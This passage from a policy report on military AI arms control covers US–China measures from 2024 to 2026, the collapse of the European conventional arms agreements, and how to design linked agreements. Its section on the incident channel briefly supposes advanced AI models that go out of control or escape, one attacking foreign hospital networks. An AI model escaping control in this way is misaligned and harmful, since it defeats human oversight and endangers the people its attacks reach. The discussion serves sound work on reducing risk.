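Cold War experience suggests that technology restrictions and risk-reduction measures can still coexist, since rivals can want to avoid an accidental war while competing over technology. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after the Cold War, and during that period Washington and Moscow set up the hotline and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. More recently, the United States and China affirmed human control over nuclear weapons two years after Washington introduced broad export controls on advanced chips.

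These cases leave open whether the timing of a restriction can do harm, a question that the American chip restrictions of November 2026 raise again. The Soviet Union had lived with the Western controls for more than a decade before the hotline existed, but a new restriction during talks is easier to read as a change of intentions. A government could reduce the harm by giving notice through the same channel, explaining which military uses it wants to prevent, and agreeing in advance that neither side will close the hotline over a trade dispute. It could also limit exchanges of information to exercises, incidents and the behaviour of weapons, which would reveal little about supply chains.

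### Rules defined by function or effect

A limit that names a type of weapon gives armies a reason to build something that does the same job under another name. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose defining regulated systems by what they do. A system would need extra oversight if it depended on modern AI methods and helped decide or advised on the use of lethal force, with or without human supervision. This definition would cover Maven as well as an autonomous drone, and a drone would stay under the rules when its operator switched it from remote control to autonomous attack.

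Even a functional definition can leave gaps. Bruun and colleagues report that in the 2025 CCW talks, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition. Most other states wanted to delete it because weapons that only injure people or damage objects might otherwise be left out. Negotiators considered a sentence stating that a weapon does not fall outside the definition merely because some uses of it kill nobody.

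The main objection to a functional definition is its breadth. The United States already opposes a rule that would cover only autonomous weapons. It would lose far more under one that also covered target recommendations, because it now relies on Maven across its forces. The proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it would require testing and monitoring, not a ban. The closest it comes to prohibiting decision support is a ban on "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers.

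Another approach is to regulate effects. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Governments could promise one another to adopt such a rule. For example, if a strike killed more than ten civilians, the army responsible would have to stop using the software to propose similar targets until it had checked the data, and publish its findings within 90 days. Under that rule, the findings on Minab would have been due at the end of May.

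Such a rule would apply whether a person or a program had chosen the target, so an army could not avoid it by having a person nominally approve targets. Outsiders could also often see what had triggered the rule, since journalists and satellite images can show that a missile hit a school. But the rule would take effect only after people had died, and a government at war would be reluctant to switch off a system it depended on. Limiting the pause to target recommendations would make it easier to accept, because Maven could still warn pilots of threats.

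Negotiators will still miss some substitutes. They took eight years after the Washington treaty to cap cruiser numbers and nineteen years after SALT I to cap warheads, and software changes much faster than ships or missiles. An agreement on military AI could therefore require its members to meet every year, compare what their armed forces had bought since the last meeting, and extend the rules to new substitutes without negotiating another treaty. But if extending the rules required consensus, the state that had gained most from a substitute could block the change.

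## What happens to the rest when one agreement fails

Even a well-designed package can lose a component when a member withdraws or stops complying. The damage depends on how the remaining components relate to the lost one. Some components work only together. A cap on autonomous drones near a border needs an agreed way of counting the drones, a declaration of how many each side has, and inspectors to check the declaration. If any of these fails, the cap becomes unreliable. Other components can replace one another. When an uncrewed boat approaches during a test, a navy may learn that it is only a test from advance notice, a marking on the boat or, if there is time, a telephone call.

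### The arithmetic of joint and replaceable components

In an invented example, a package has three components that fail independently, each with an 80 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If the package needs all three, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 per cent. If it needs only one, it fails only when all three do, so its chance is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 99.2 per cent.

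Now add a 15 per cent chance of a political break, such as a war between the members, that ends all three at once.

| Risk | All three needed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 0.512 | 0.992 |
| Independent failures and a political break | 0.435 | 0.843 |

The 15 per cent chance of a break makes the replaceable package almost twenty times as likely to fail, and adding components hardly helps. A fourth component would raise the package's chance of holding from 0.843 to 0.849, and no number of components could raise it above 0.85. Reducing the chance of a break to 10 per cent would raise the package's chance of holding to 0.893.

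Shared causes are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the record of any single agreement. Counting both risks, each component in the example lasts 68 per cent of the time. An analyst who knew only that figure and assumed that failures were independent would give the replaceable package a 97 per cent chance of holding, when the true figure is 84. For the package that needs all three components, the same mistake gives 31 per cent instead of 44. Simultaneous failures defeat a package that relies on its surviving components, but they do less harm to one that a single failure would have ended anyway.

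A single political change can weaken several measures on military AI at once. After its change of administration, the United States stopped supporting the UN resolutions on the subject, the REAIM documents and its own Political Declaration. Counting these as three independent American commitments would therefore have been too optimistic.

### The European agreements

The best-documented collapse of a connected set of agreements is that of the agreements on conventional forces in Europe. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, capped tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and let members inspect one another's units. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The Vienna Document, unlike the two treaties, is politically but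 not legally binding.

The OSCE's *A Framework for Arms Control* (December 1996) set out to make the CFE Treaty, the Vienna Document and several other texts into "a web of interlocking and mutually reinforcing arms control obligations and commitments". It treats the CFE Treaty as the core of military stability and the Vienna Document as a source of transparency. States can negotiate later agreements separately, but those agreements also count as part of the web. The framework calls for full implementation at all times, including in a crisis, but has no rule for what members should do about the other agreements if one collapses.

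The web came apart over sixteen years.

| Date | Agreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2007 | CFE | Russia suspends the treaty, ending inspections on its territory |
| 2011 | CFE | NATO members stop sending Russia their data, and Russia stops sending its yearly totals |
| April 2012 | Open Skies | Georgia suspends the treaty towards Russia alone |
| 2015 | CFE | Russia leaves the treaty's consultative group |
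| 22 November 2020 | Open Skies | The United States withdraws |
| 18 December 2021 | Open Skies | Russia withdraws |
| January 2022 | Vienna Document | Russia halts inspections, citing Covid-19 |
| From February 2022 | Vienna Document | Ukraine stops reporting, and other members stop sending data to Russia and Belarus |
| 7 November 2023 | CFE | Russia withdraws, and NATO members announce that they will suspend the treaty |

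### What the survivors could replace

The CFE Treaty allowed almost 50 inspections a year in Russia until 2007, according to *A Framework for Arms Control* (Richter, 2021), a study published by the Austrian defence ministry. In 2021, the Vienna Document allowed three visits a year to Russian units, plus three inspections of areas where exercises might be taking place. Such visits had already existed alongside the CFE inspections, so they were hardly a replacement. The visits covered only active combat units, not depots or naval infantry, and nothing replaced the treaty's legal caps on weapons.

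Observation flights filled more of the gap. Their photographs were detailed enough to distinguish an infantry fighting vehicle from other armoured vehicles, and crews could choose a route at short notice and fly below the clouds. Between March and July 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Western members flew 22 missions over Russia and Ukraine. But the photographs could not show what was inside a shed, which CFE inspectors could sometimes check.

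When the Open Skies flights over Russia ended in turn, the United States still had its satellites. Many other members had none, as the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* notes, and became more dependent on what allies chose to show them. They also lost evidence that a satellite owner cannot supply. The pictures from the flights were hard to dismiss as forgeries because officers from both the observing and the observed state were on board each flight and every member could buy the pictures.

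It is less clear that the losses made war more likely. In June 2008 a CFE inspection near the Georgian town of Gori found an unusual concentration of troops and new, undeclared weapons, but the report attracted no political attention, and war broke out in August. Before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, governments could see Russian troops massing even without inspections. Douglas (2025) points out in *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security* that the agreements were never meant to prevent a war of aggression. They were better suited to reassuring governments that a neighbour was not preparing to attack, and the loss of that reassurance probably matters most.

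### Why they failed

One explanation is that failure spread from each agreement to the next. The clearest example is within the Open Skies Treaty, which Russia started to leave after the United States left. *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer, 2021) reports that Vladimir Putin approved the withdrawal after the Biden administration said it would not rejoin. Russia had made 87 per cent of its flights over Europe, so it gave up information it evidently valued in order to stay on equal terms with the United States.

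Failure spread more slowly between agreements, and in a different way. With the CFE Treaty defunct, Western governments wanted a stronger Vienna Document, with lower thresholds for announcing exercises. Russia refused, partly because it suspected them of using the document as a substitute for new limits on forces. The treaty's failure had led to demands that the Vienna Document was not designed to meet, and the dispute over those demands kept members from updating it. But members had still agreed on a modest revision in 2011, four years after Russia suspended the CFE Treaty, and Open Skies flights over Russia continued for more than a decade after the suspension. Over such a long period, other causes could also have contributed to the later failures.

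The same political conflict also affected all three agreements. In 1999 the CFE members signed an updated treaty that replaced limits on two blocs with limits on each country. Russia ratified it, but NATO members refused to until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. In 2011, talks among 34 states on a fresh start failed over whether to recognise Georgia's borders from before the 2008 war. That dispute also affected Open Skies. Russia restricted flights near the two breakaway regions of Georgia that it had recognised as states, and Georgia responded by barring Russian flights. According to Janes, the United States cited those restrictions and a dispute over an airfield in occupied Crimea when it announced its withdrawal. The war in Ukraine then ended most of what remained of the three agreements.

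Richter, a retired German colonel who took part in some of this diplomacy, argues that tying arms control to territorial disputes destroyed arms control without settling the disputes. NATO governments disagreed because Russia had promised to withdraw those forces when it signed the updated treaty's final act. Both views can be right about 1999 to 2011, but Richter's argument explains less after 2014, when Russia was annexing territory itself.

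A third possibility is that states left when an agreement no longer suited them. By 2007 the CFE Treaty still balanced NATO against the Warsaw Pact, which had dissolved in 1991. It also limited where Russia could station forces within its own borders, and did not cover the Baltic states, which had joined NATO. The United States said satellites gave it better pictures than Open Skies flights, and didn't want to pay for new aircraft. Joe Biden criticised the US withdrawal from Open Skies as a candidate but stood by it as president, which suggests the reasons went beyond one administration's dislike of treaties. Russia halted Vienna Document inspections a month before it invaded Ukraine, when it would have least wanted inspectors there.

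An agreement in the western Balkans helps separate these explanations. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia still observe an arms control agreement from June 1996 that resembles the CFE Treaty. The OSCE's *Joint statement of the States Parties* (2026) credits it with the destruction of more than 10,000 weapons. If failure spread easily between connected agreements, this one should have suffered too, because it belongs to the same OSCE framework. It survived among parties that were not on opposite sides of the conflict between Russia and the West and still found the agreement useful. One small agreement is weak evidence, but together with the dates it suggests that the shared conflict caused most of the damage. States' own interests then largely decided who left first and which agreement they left. The spread of failure best explains Russia's departure from Open Skies.

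### What remains in 2026

The CFE Treaty no longer limits Russian or NATO forces. Open Skies continues without its two largest members, and its commission still meets every month in Vienna, according to the OSCE's *Key documents*. The Vienna Document works better than the politics around it suggest. In December 2025 Douglas found that officers still carried out inspections or visits under it every week somewhere in the OSCE area. Most members report reliably, but some near Russia withhold sensitive data from certain states, and others respond only in part or not at all. Any AI measures added to the document would follow the same pattern, with information passing mostly between governments that have little reason to fear each other.

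European diplomats told the Financial Times in November 2026 that they were ready to discuss reviving Open Skies and limits on missile deployments with Russia (Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia*, 2026). But Yulia Zhdanova, Russia's chief negotiator on military security in Vienna, said that talks with the West on conventional arms were unworkable until the two sides dealt with the root causes of the security crisis (Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas*, 2026). A day later, she questioned whether the OSCE should have any role in a future arms control mechanism (Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control*, 2026). Russia now wants a political settlement before arms control, much as NATO did when it refused to ratify the updated CFE Treaty.

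### Which components to tie together

A component of a package is severable if it can stay in force after another has failed. Negotiators can write severability into the package, or they can state that if one part ends, the others end too.

Tying components together gives each side more to lose by leaving, which makes collapse less likely but more damaging. Suppose, in another invented example, that a trade of two limits is worth 2 points to each side and a hotline is worth 3. The trade has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing. If the hotline is separate and certain to survive, the package is worth 0.7 × 2 + 3, or 4.4 points. If the hotline ends with the trade, a collapse loses all 5 points, so the tie is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of collapse below 12 per cent. It cannot do so if half of the original 30 per cent comes from a political break that no penalty would prevent, because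 the chance of collapse would then stay at 15 per cent or more.

Nuclear arms control offers a historical example. In 2000 the Russian parliament approved START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, on the condition that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty survived. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II. The earlier START I had no such condition in its text, and its inspections continued until 2009, although Moscow had warned in 1991 that it might leave if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty.

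Severability also has a drawback, because a state may keep the parts it likes and drop the rest. After December 2007, Russia admitted no CFE inspectors and sent only yearly totals of its weapons, yet it kept its seat in the consultative group. NATO members went on sending Russia their own data until 2011, so for almost four years Russia received much more information than it gave.

A state can also suspend an agreement with one partner while keeping it with the others. Georgia stopped Russian flights in 2012 but stayed in the Open Skies Treaty with everyone else, and this worked for several years. In late 2017 Russia stopped accepting this and blocked the yearly allocation of flights, which needed every member's consent. The dispute between two members therefore stopped ordinary flights for all of them in 2018. Only one special flight took place that year, after a clash between Russia and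 Ukraine in the Kerch Strait.

Negotiators should link the measures that states accepted only in exchange for one another, and keep separate those that each side would want even without the others. If a state agreed to give notice of its tests in return for a cap on drones, it should be free to stop giving notice when the other side breaks the cap. A hotline should stay open even if both of those measures end, because each side would want it anyway.

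### Exits, technical channels and review dates

Withdrawal clauses can give the remaining members time to adjust. Both the United States and Russia gave the six months' notice that the Open Skies Treaty required. But the treaty left some important questions unsettled. After the United States left, Russia wanted assurances that European members would let it keep observing American bases in Europe and would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States, and it was not satisfied with their answers. An agreement on military AI could settle in advance what members may share with a state that has left. It could also require inspections to continue throughout the notice period, since six months' notice is of little use if a government can change its weapons' software on the first day.

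The CFE Treaty had rules for withdrawal but none for suspension. When Russia suspended its participation in 2007, the other members had to work out what they still owed it, and they took four years to respond in kind. A suspension clause in a military AI agreement might let the other members withhold the same data or visits that the suspending state had withheld, and require a meeting within, say, 30 days. Their response would then be proportionate and could come sooner.

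An informal text may give members no time to adjust at all. Russia halted Vienna Document inspections without six months' notice or formal withdrawal.

Separate technical channels are useful because officers can keep them running when diplomats are not talking. Zagorski (2024) lists several, including the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the nuclear risk reduction centres of 1987, and the contacts that American and Russian forces set up in 2015 to avoid clashes in Syria. The Syria contacts began a year after Russia annexed Crimea, so such channels do not need good relations. Zagorski also distinguishes stand-alone confidence-building measures, such as those in the Vienna Document, from those built into a treaty that limits forces, such as CFE. Stand-alone measures can outlast the limits, but states may allow less access when they get no limits in return, and the figures of three inspections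 rather than 50 suggest how much less.

Technical channels also need experienced staff. Douglas reports that several states have cut their inspection staff and that experienced officers are leaving, while their successors have known the OSCE only in a state of emergency. If a ceasefire in Ukraine required inspectors, governments might have to train some of them from scratch. Under a package on military AI, states could use joint exercises to keep their specialists in practice while inspections were suspended.

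Regular review conferences were not enough to save the CFE Treaty. At the third, in 2006, members could not agree on a final document. They had already negotiated an update to the treaty, but ratification was the obstacle. An agreement could avoid this problem by putting technical details, such as the list of systems it covers, in an annex that members can revise without ratifying the whole agreement again.

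Negotiators also have to decide what happens if a review fails. If the old terms continue, as they did under CFE, the state that benefits from them has little reason to accept new ones, and the others may eventually withdraw. If the agreement expires, both sides have a reason to bargain, but a bad political year can end it, and New START has lapsed without a successor. For military AI, the limits could expire unless members renewed them, while the hotline and notices of tests continued indefinitely.

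## The measures agreed between the United States and China

Between 2024 and 2026, the United States and China agreed on their military AI measures piecemeal rather than as one package, under two American presidents and with different ministries handling different parts. The published texts do not refer to one another, so each measure could outlast the others, but several may not work alone.

| Component | Announced | Where it is recorded | Position in late November 2026 |
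|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Both governments' accounts of a meeting | A principle with no procedure attached |
| AI dialogue | September 2026 | Texts from both governments | No report of a November session |
| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Texts from both governments | No announced start date |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | September 2026 | Chinese text, with both governments reporting faster work | No report of a signing |
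| Human involvement in major military action | November 2026 | An American minister's television interview | No joint text |

### The nuclear statement of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to both governments, the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. A round of talks on AI between American and Chinese officials in Geneva that May had produced no joint text.

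The nuclear statement is narrower than existing American policy. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to *informing* and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. The Lima wording covers only the decision. If one program reported incoming missiles, another ranked the possible responses, and a leader had eight minutes to choose one, a human would still have made the decision, even though everything the leader knew came from software.

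The statement therefore rules out a fully automatic launch. Neither country is known to have planned one, so the statement probably required no change in either arsenal. It is valuable because a later government that automated its launch decisions would be breaking a principle its own country had publicly accepted, though one president's statement does not legally bind the next.

### What the two governments announced in September 2026

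The next measures came out of trade talks. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed what Sedensky (2026, *Bessent*) calls a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit three days later.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the result, which match closely. Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House used "super intelligence", which Donald Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". It also promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text has "in" November.

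The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The Chinese text, published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh among the numbered items but mentions the memorandum in a sentence below the list. This layout suggests that officials regarded the AI channel and the military memorandum as separate matters. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments spoke of accelerating work on the memorandum.

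### Whether the dialogue has met and the memorandum is signed

Whether the dialogue has met depends on whether the September trade consultations count as a meeting. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two trade teams discussed AI during those consultations, which is presumably why both governments called the November session the "next" exchange. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and at what level, and the ministry referred the question to the department in charge (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*).

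The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said on 10 November that the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Bessent said the same evening that the countries were still establishing the dialogue, as Shi and Liu reported in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as scheduled for that month.

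The armed forces met more often. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). The Chinese defence ministry said the talks covered how to carry out what the presidents had agreed (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S*, 2026). Officers met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times, *China, US militaries hold working group meeting*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a signed memorandum. Eight weeks is a short time to negotiate a military text, so the delay alone is not a sign of failure.

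### Three versions of the November understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. In September, Xi had already urged leaders to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi therefore plausibly accepted some such principle. But the claim that it covers military decisions rests on Bessent's account, and neither government has published a joint text.

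AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the understanding in three ways. The broadest is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human involved. Four hypothetical cases show how far these versions differ.

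| Case | Humans in any military decision | No autonomy in major actions | No major operation launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone finds and sinks an uncrewed patrol boat by itself | Breach | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A commander orders a swarm to attack a port, and the drones choose the targets | Breach | Breach, if the attack is major | Allowed |
| Officers quickly approve 1,000 targets that software proposed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
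| Software starts a large missile attack without an order | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The broadest version would be an important limit because it would cover every autonomous weapon. The narrowest resembles the Lima statement extended to conventional war, and both countries' armed forces probably comply with it already. All three versions allow hurried approval of machine-generated target lists, which was the main concern about decision-support systems in the Iran war.

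Nobody has publicly defined "major". It could refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the value of the target or the risk of escalation. Sinking one unmanned boat in disputed waters would be minor by the first three measures and possibly major by the last. "Involved" is just as vague, because it could mean approving each target, approving the plan, or monitoring the attack with the power to stop it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

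The wording could also weaken the older nuclear component. Using a nuclear weapon is a major military action, so both statements apply to it, but "involvement" is weaker than "control". If later texts use only "involvement", a government could argue that this word has replaced "control". Repeating the Lima sentence in the next joint text would prevent this.

### Whether the incident channel covers military incidents

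Available descriptions of the channel mostly concern advanced AI models, whoever operates them. Bessent spoke of promptly notifying each other of serious incidents involving either country's models, and of exchanging methods for testing models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The clearest Chinese description is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, which cites people involved in the negotiations. It proposes that the dialogue define a "major risk" and decide which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report. Its examples are models that go out of control or escape.

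A laboratory's model that escaped and attacked hospital networks abroad would fit these descriptions. A naval drone that rammed a foreign ship because its small navigation program failed probably would not, although the American phrase from September about incidents affecting national security is broad enough to include it. A military hacking tool built on a commercial model could fall under both the AI channel and the military one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel.

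Leaving it unclear whether the channel covers military equipment could do more harm than having no channel, because one side may treat the absence of a notice as evidence. Suppose a Chinese drone behaves dangerously near an American ship, and American analysts think a fault and a provocation equally likely. They believe that China reports 90 per cent of faults through the channel and never reports a provocation. If no notice arrives, they will lower their estimate of the probability of a fault from 50 to 9 per cent. But if China assumes the channel is only for laboratory models, it would have sent no notice in either case, and the estimate should have stayed at 50 per cent. The two governments could remove this danger by stating publicly that the channel does not cover military equipment, even if they cannot yet agree to include it.

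As of mid-November, public statements also did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). A finance or technology ministry could sensibly handle a warning about an escaped model, since it would need to contact companies. It would be badly placed to explain what a drone was doing, because it would first have to find the navy unit concerned. If a message passed through two ministries in each country and each handover took fifteen minutes, it would take an hour to reach anyone who could recall the drone.

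### Which components need the memorandum

The memorandum would matter most to the November understanding. If an autonomous weapon fired without permission, its owner would need to tell the other side's commanders, before they responded, that nobody had ordered the attack. A military line with named duty officers could carry that message. Without one, each government would know what its rival had promised but have no quick way to learn whether a breach was deliberate.

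The AI incident channel depends less on the memorandum, since it could be limited to civilian models. It would still need a rule for passing on events that turned out to be military. The nuclear statement depends on the memorandum least, because each country can keep humans in charge of its own launch decisions without contacting the other. A fast line between them would still help if a warning system raised a false alarm.

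The existing rules for encounters at sea are discussed at an annual meeting. American researchers have proposed using it to add uncrewed vessels to the rules, which may be quicker than negotiating a new agreement. Officers were still using that forum in November 2026, when they met in Shanghai, though the Chinese summary of the talks does not mention AI.

### Tariffs and chips

The trade dispute affects the AI measures partly because the same people handle both. Bessent negotiates with He Lifeng over tariffs, agricultural purchases and rare earths, and the first exchange on AI took place in the same consultations. The governments have set up a Board of Trade to choose goods worth $30 billion in each direction for lower tariffs (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). Their tariff truce is due to expire in January 2027 (Sedensky's *Treasury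 Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026)), and the presidents are to decide its future when they meet in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could lose its negotiators and its place on the agenda, even if neither side objects to anything in it.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese customers could rent computing power. American companies with a licence may still sell China the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own.

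Asked about this competition, Bessent said it would not affect the understanding on military AI. He is largely right about the two countries' interests, as the Cold War hotline's survival alongside technology embargoes suggests. But competition can change how much a country gives up by keeping a promise. A country that expects to have weaker software may want to let it act faster, and one that expects to lose its communications early in a war has a strong reason to build weapons that can fight without them.

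Bessent's remarks also show how competition could enter the talks. In the same interview, he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If China notified the United States of an incident with such a model, American officials might treat the notice as an admission. Chinese officials would foresee this and have less reason to send it.

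The events of that week modestly support Bessent's view, since they show that a restriction shortly before a meeting does not always stop it. China has previously cancelled military or arms control talks because of Taiwan, but this time the presidents met as planned and the Shanghai talks began two days after the new chip rules. However, Xi was hosting the Pacific summit and had reason to avoid a public quarrel. The missing AI session could be connected to the chip rules, but the dialogue had been slow to start even before 16 November.

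### The General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command

In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. Nearly 120 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against, and more than 40 abstained. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against it, and China abstained.

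The American vote appears to contradict the Lima statement. A new administration had taken office between the two, and it also opposed other UN resolutions on military AI. But the change of administration cannot explain the French and British votes. Both governments had joined the United States in 2022 in committing to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and neither had abandoned that commitment. They evidently accepted the principle but objected to how the resolution stated it.

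One likely reason is that the Lima statement does not cover command, control and communication systems. These include warning sensors, data links and planning software, which nuclear-armed states are modernising and where they expect AI to help. A government can therefore promise that a person will decide on nuclear use while rejecting scrutiny of the systems that inform that person.

Another difference between the two texts is what the United States gained from each. Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which gave the United States some reassurance about a Chinese arsenal it fears. Most of the states that voted for the resolution have no nuclear weapons, so they had nothing equivalent to offer. They could also bring the subject back every year, ask for reports, and connect it to their wider demand for nuclear disarmament. Biden and Xi controlled any follow-up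 to their own statement and arranged for none.

This makes a bilateral pledge easier to obtain but also easier to forget. If the Lima statement lapses, the United Kingdom, France, India and the other nuclear-armed states have no formal standing to complain, although a mistaken launch could affect all of them. The resolution has broad support, but not from the states whose conduct it addresses. As a middle course, the five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear-armed, could adopt the Lima sentence together. That would bring in Russia, France and the United Kingdom without opening the question of warning systems. However, it would leave out the other four nuclear-armed states, and warning systems are the most likely way for AI to contribute to a disaster.

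### The record of the hotlines

Washington and Beijing agreed on a presidential hotline in 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. Neither has been reliable in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and the American ambassador spent many hours trying to find an official who would take a call. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times the United States had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

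The case closest to an AI incident is that of the Chinese balloon that drifted across the United States in early February 2023. Beijing said that it was a civilian craft blown off course by wind. American officials did not believe that it was civilian, although they later thought that weather might have helped to divert it. After an American fighter shot it down, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, even though the link between them worked. A software fault in an uncrewed boat could easily lead to the same sequence, in which the craft strays, one government gives an innocent explanation, the other does not believe it, and the two do not talk.

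One explanation for China's silence on crisis channels is that its officers may not speak for the government until leaders have decided what to say, which takes longest in the most serious events. Chinese strategists have also argued that these channels reward the United States for operating close to China's coast, as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. If this second reason is the main one, better equipment will not help, because China is staying silent to make American patrols riskier.

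Some calls between the two militaries have got through. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, by phone to say that none was coming, and reached him again in January 2021. The calls became widely known only because journalists described them in a book. The public record may therefore understate how often such contacts work, because a crisis that a call prevents leaves less evidence than one in which nobody answers.

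Optimists can point to this and to the number of recent contacts. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and officers from the two countries met twice in November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an AI crisis happens. The incident channel may also avoid the worst weakness of the hotlines. In 1999 and 2001 the United States needed an angry Chinese government to answer the telephone. With a notification channel, the government whose system has failed makes the contact, and it has a strong interest in being believed.

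A sceptic would say the two governments have agreed only to measures that require nothing of them. They affirmed a nuclear principle they already followed, announced a channel without saying who would answer it, and disclosed their understanding on military action only in a minister's interview. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also rejected global AI regulation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). On this view, the announcements mainly gave the two leaders something to show after summits that settled little on trade.

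The sceptics are right that, as of late November, no component had changed what either armed force must do. But they may be too quick to dismiss the memorandum, the least publicised component and the one on which officers have done the most visible work. Its usefulness will depend on procedural provisions, such as who may answer a message, how soon, and whether the answer can wait for political approval. Washington and Moscow exchange test messages on their hotline every hour. If the memorandum required even one test a day, each side would learn long before a crisis whether anyone was there to answer.

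## Conditions for success and the design of a package

A package can succeed at three levels: governments agree on it, they comply with it, and their compliance reduces risk or harm. The American-Chinese measures have so far achieved little beyond the first, and past arms control has often reached one level without the next.

### Agreement, compliance and harm

| Measure | Agreement | Compliance | Less harm |
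|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on gas projectiles, 1899 | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on expanding bullets, 1899 | Yes | Mostly | Doubtful |
| Rules for submarines, 1930 and 1936 | Yes | Not for long once war began | Hardly any |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Probably some |
| Restraint on neutron bombs | No formal agreement | States held back anyway | Probably some |

At Ypres on 22 April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. When the Allies protested, Germany replied that the 1899 ban covered only projectiles. The wording supported this, but Germany had already fired gas shells twice, with little effect.

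Armies have mostly kept to the ban on expanding bullets, but it is hard to say whom the ban has helped. These bullets cause worse wounds, but they are also less likely to pass through one person and hit another, and many police forces use them.

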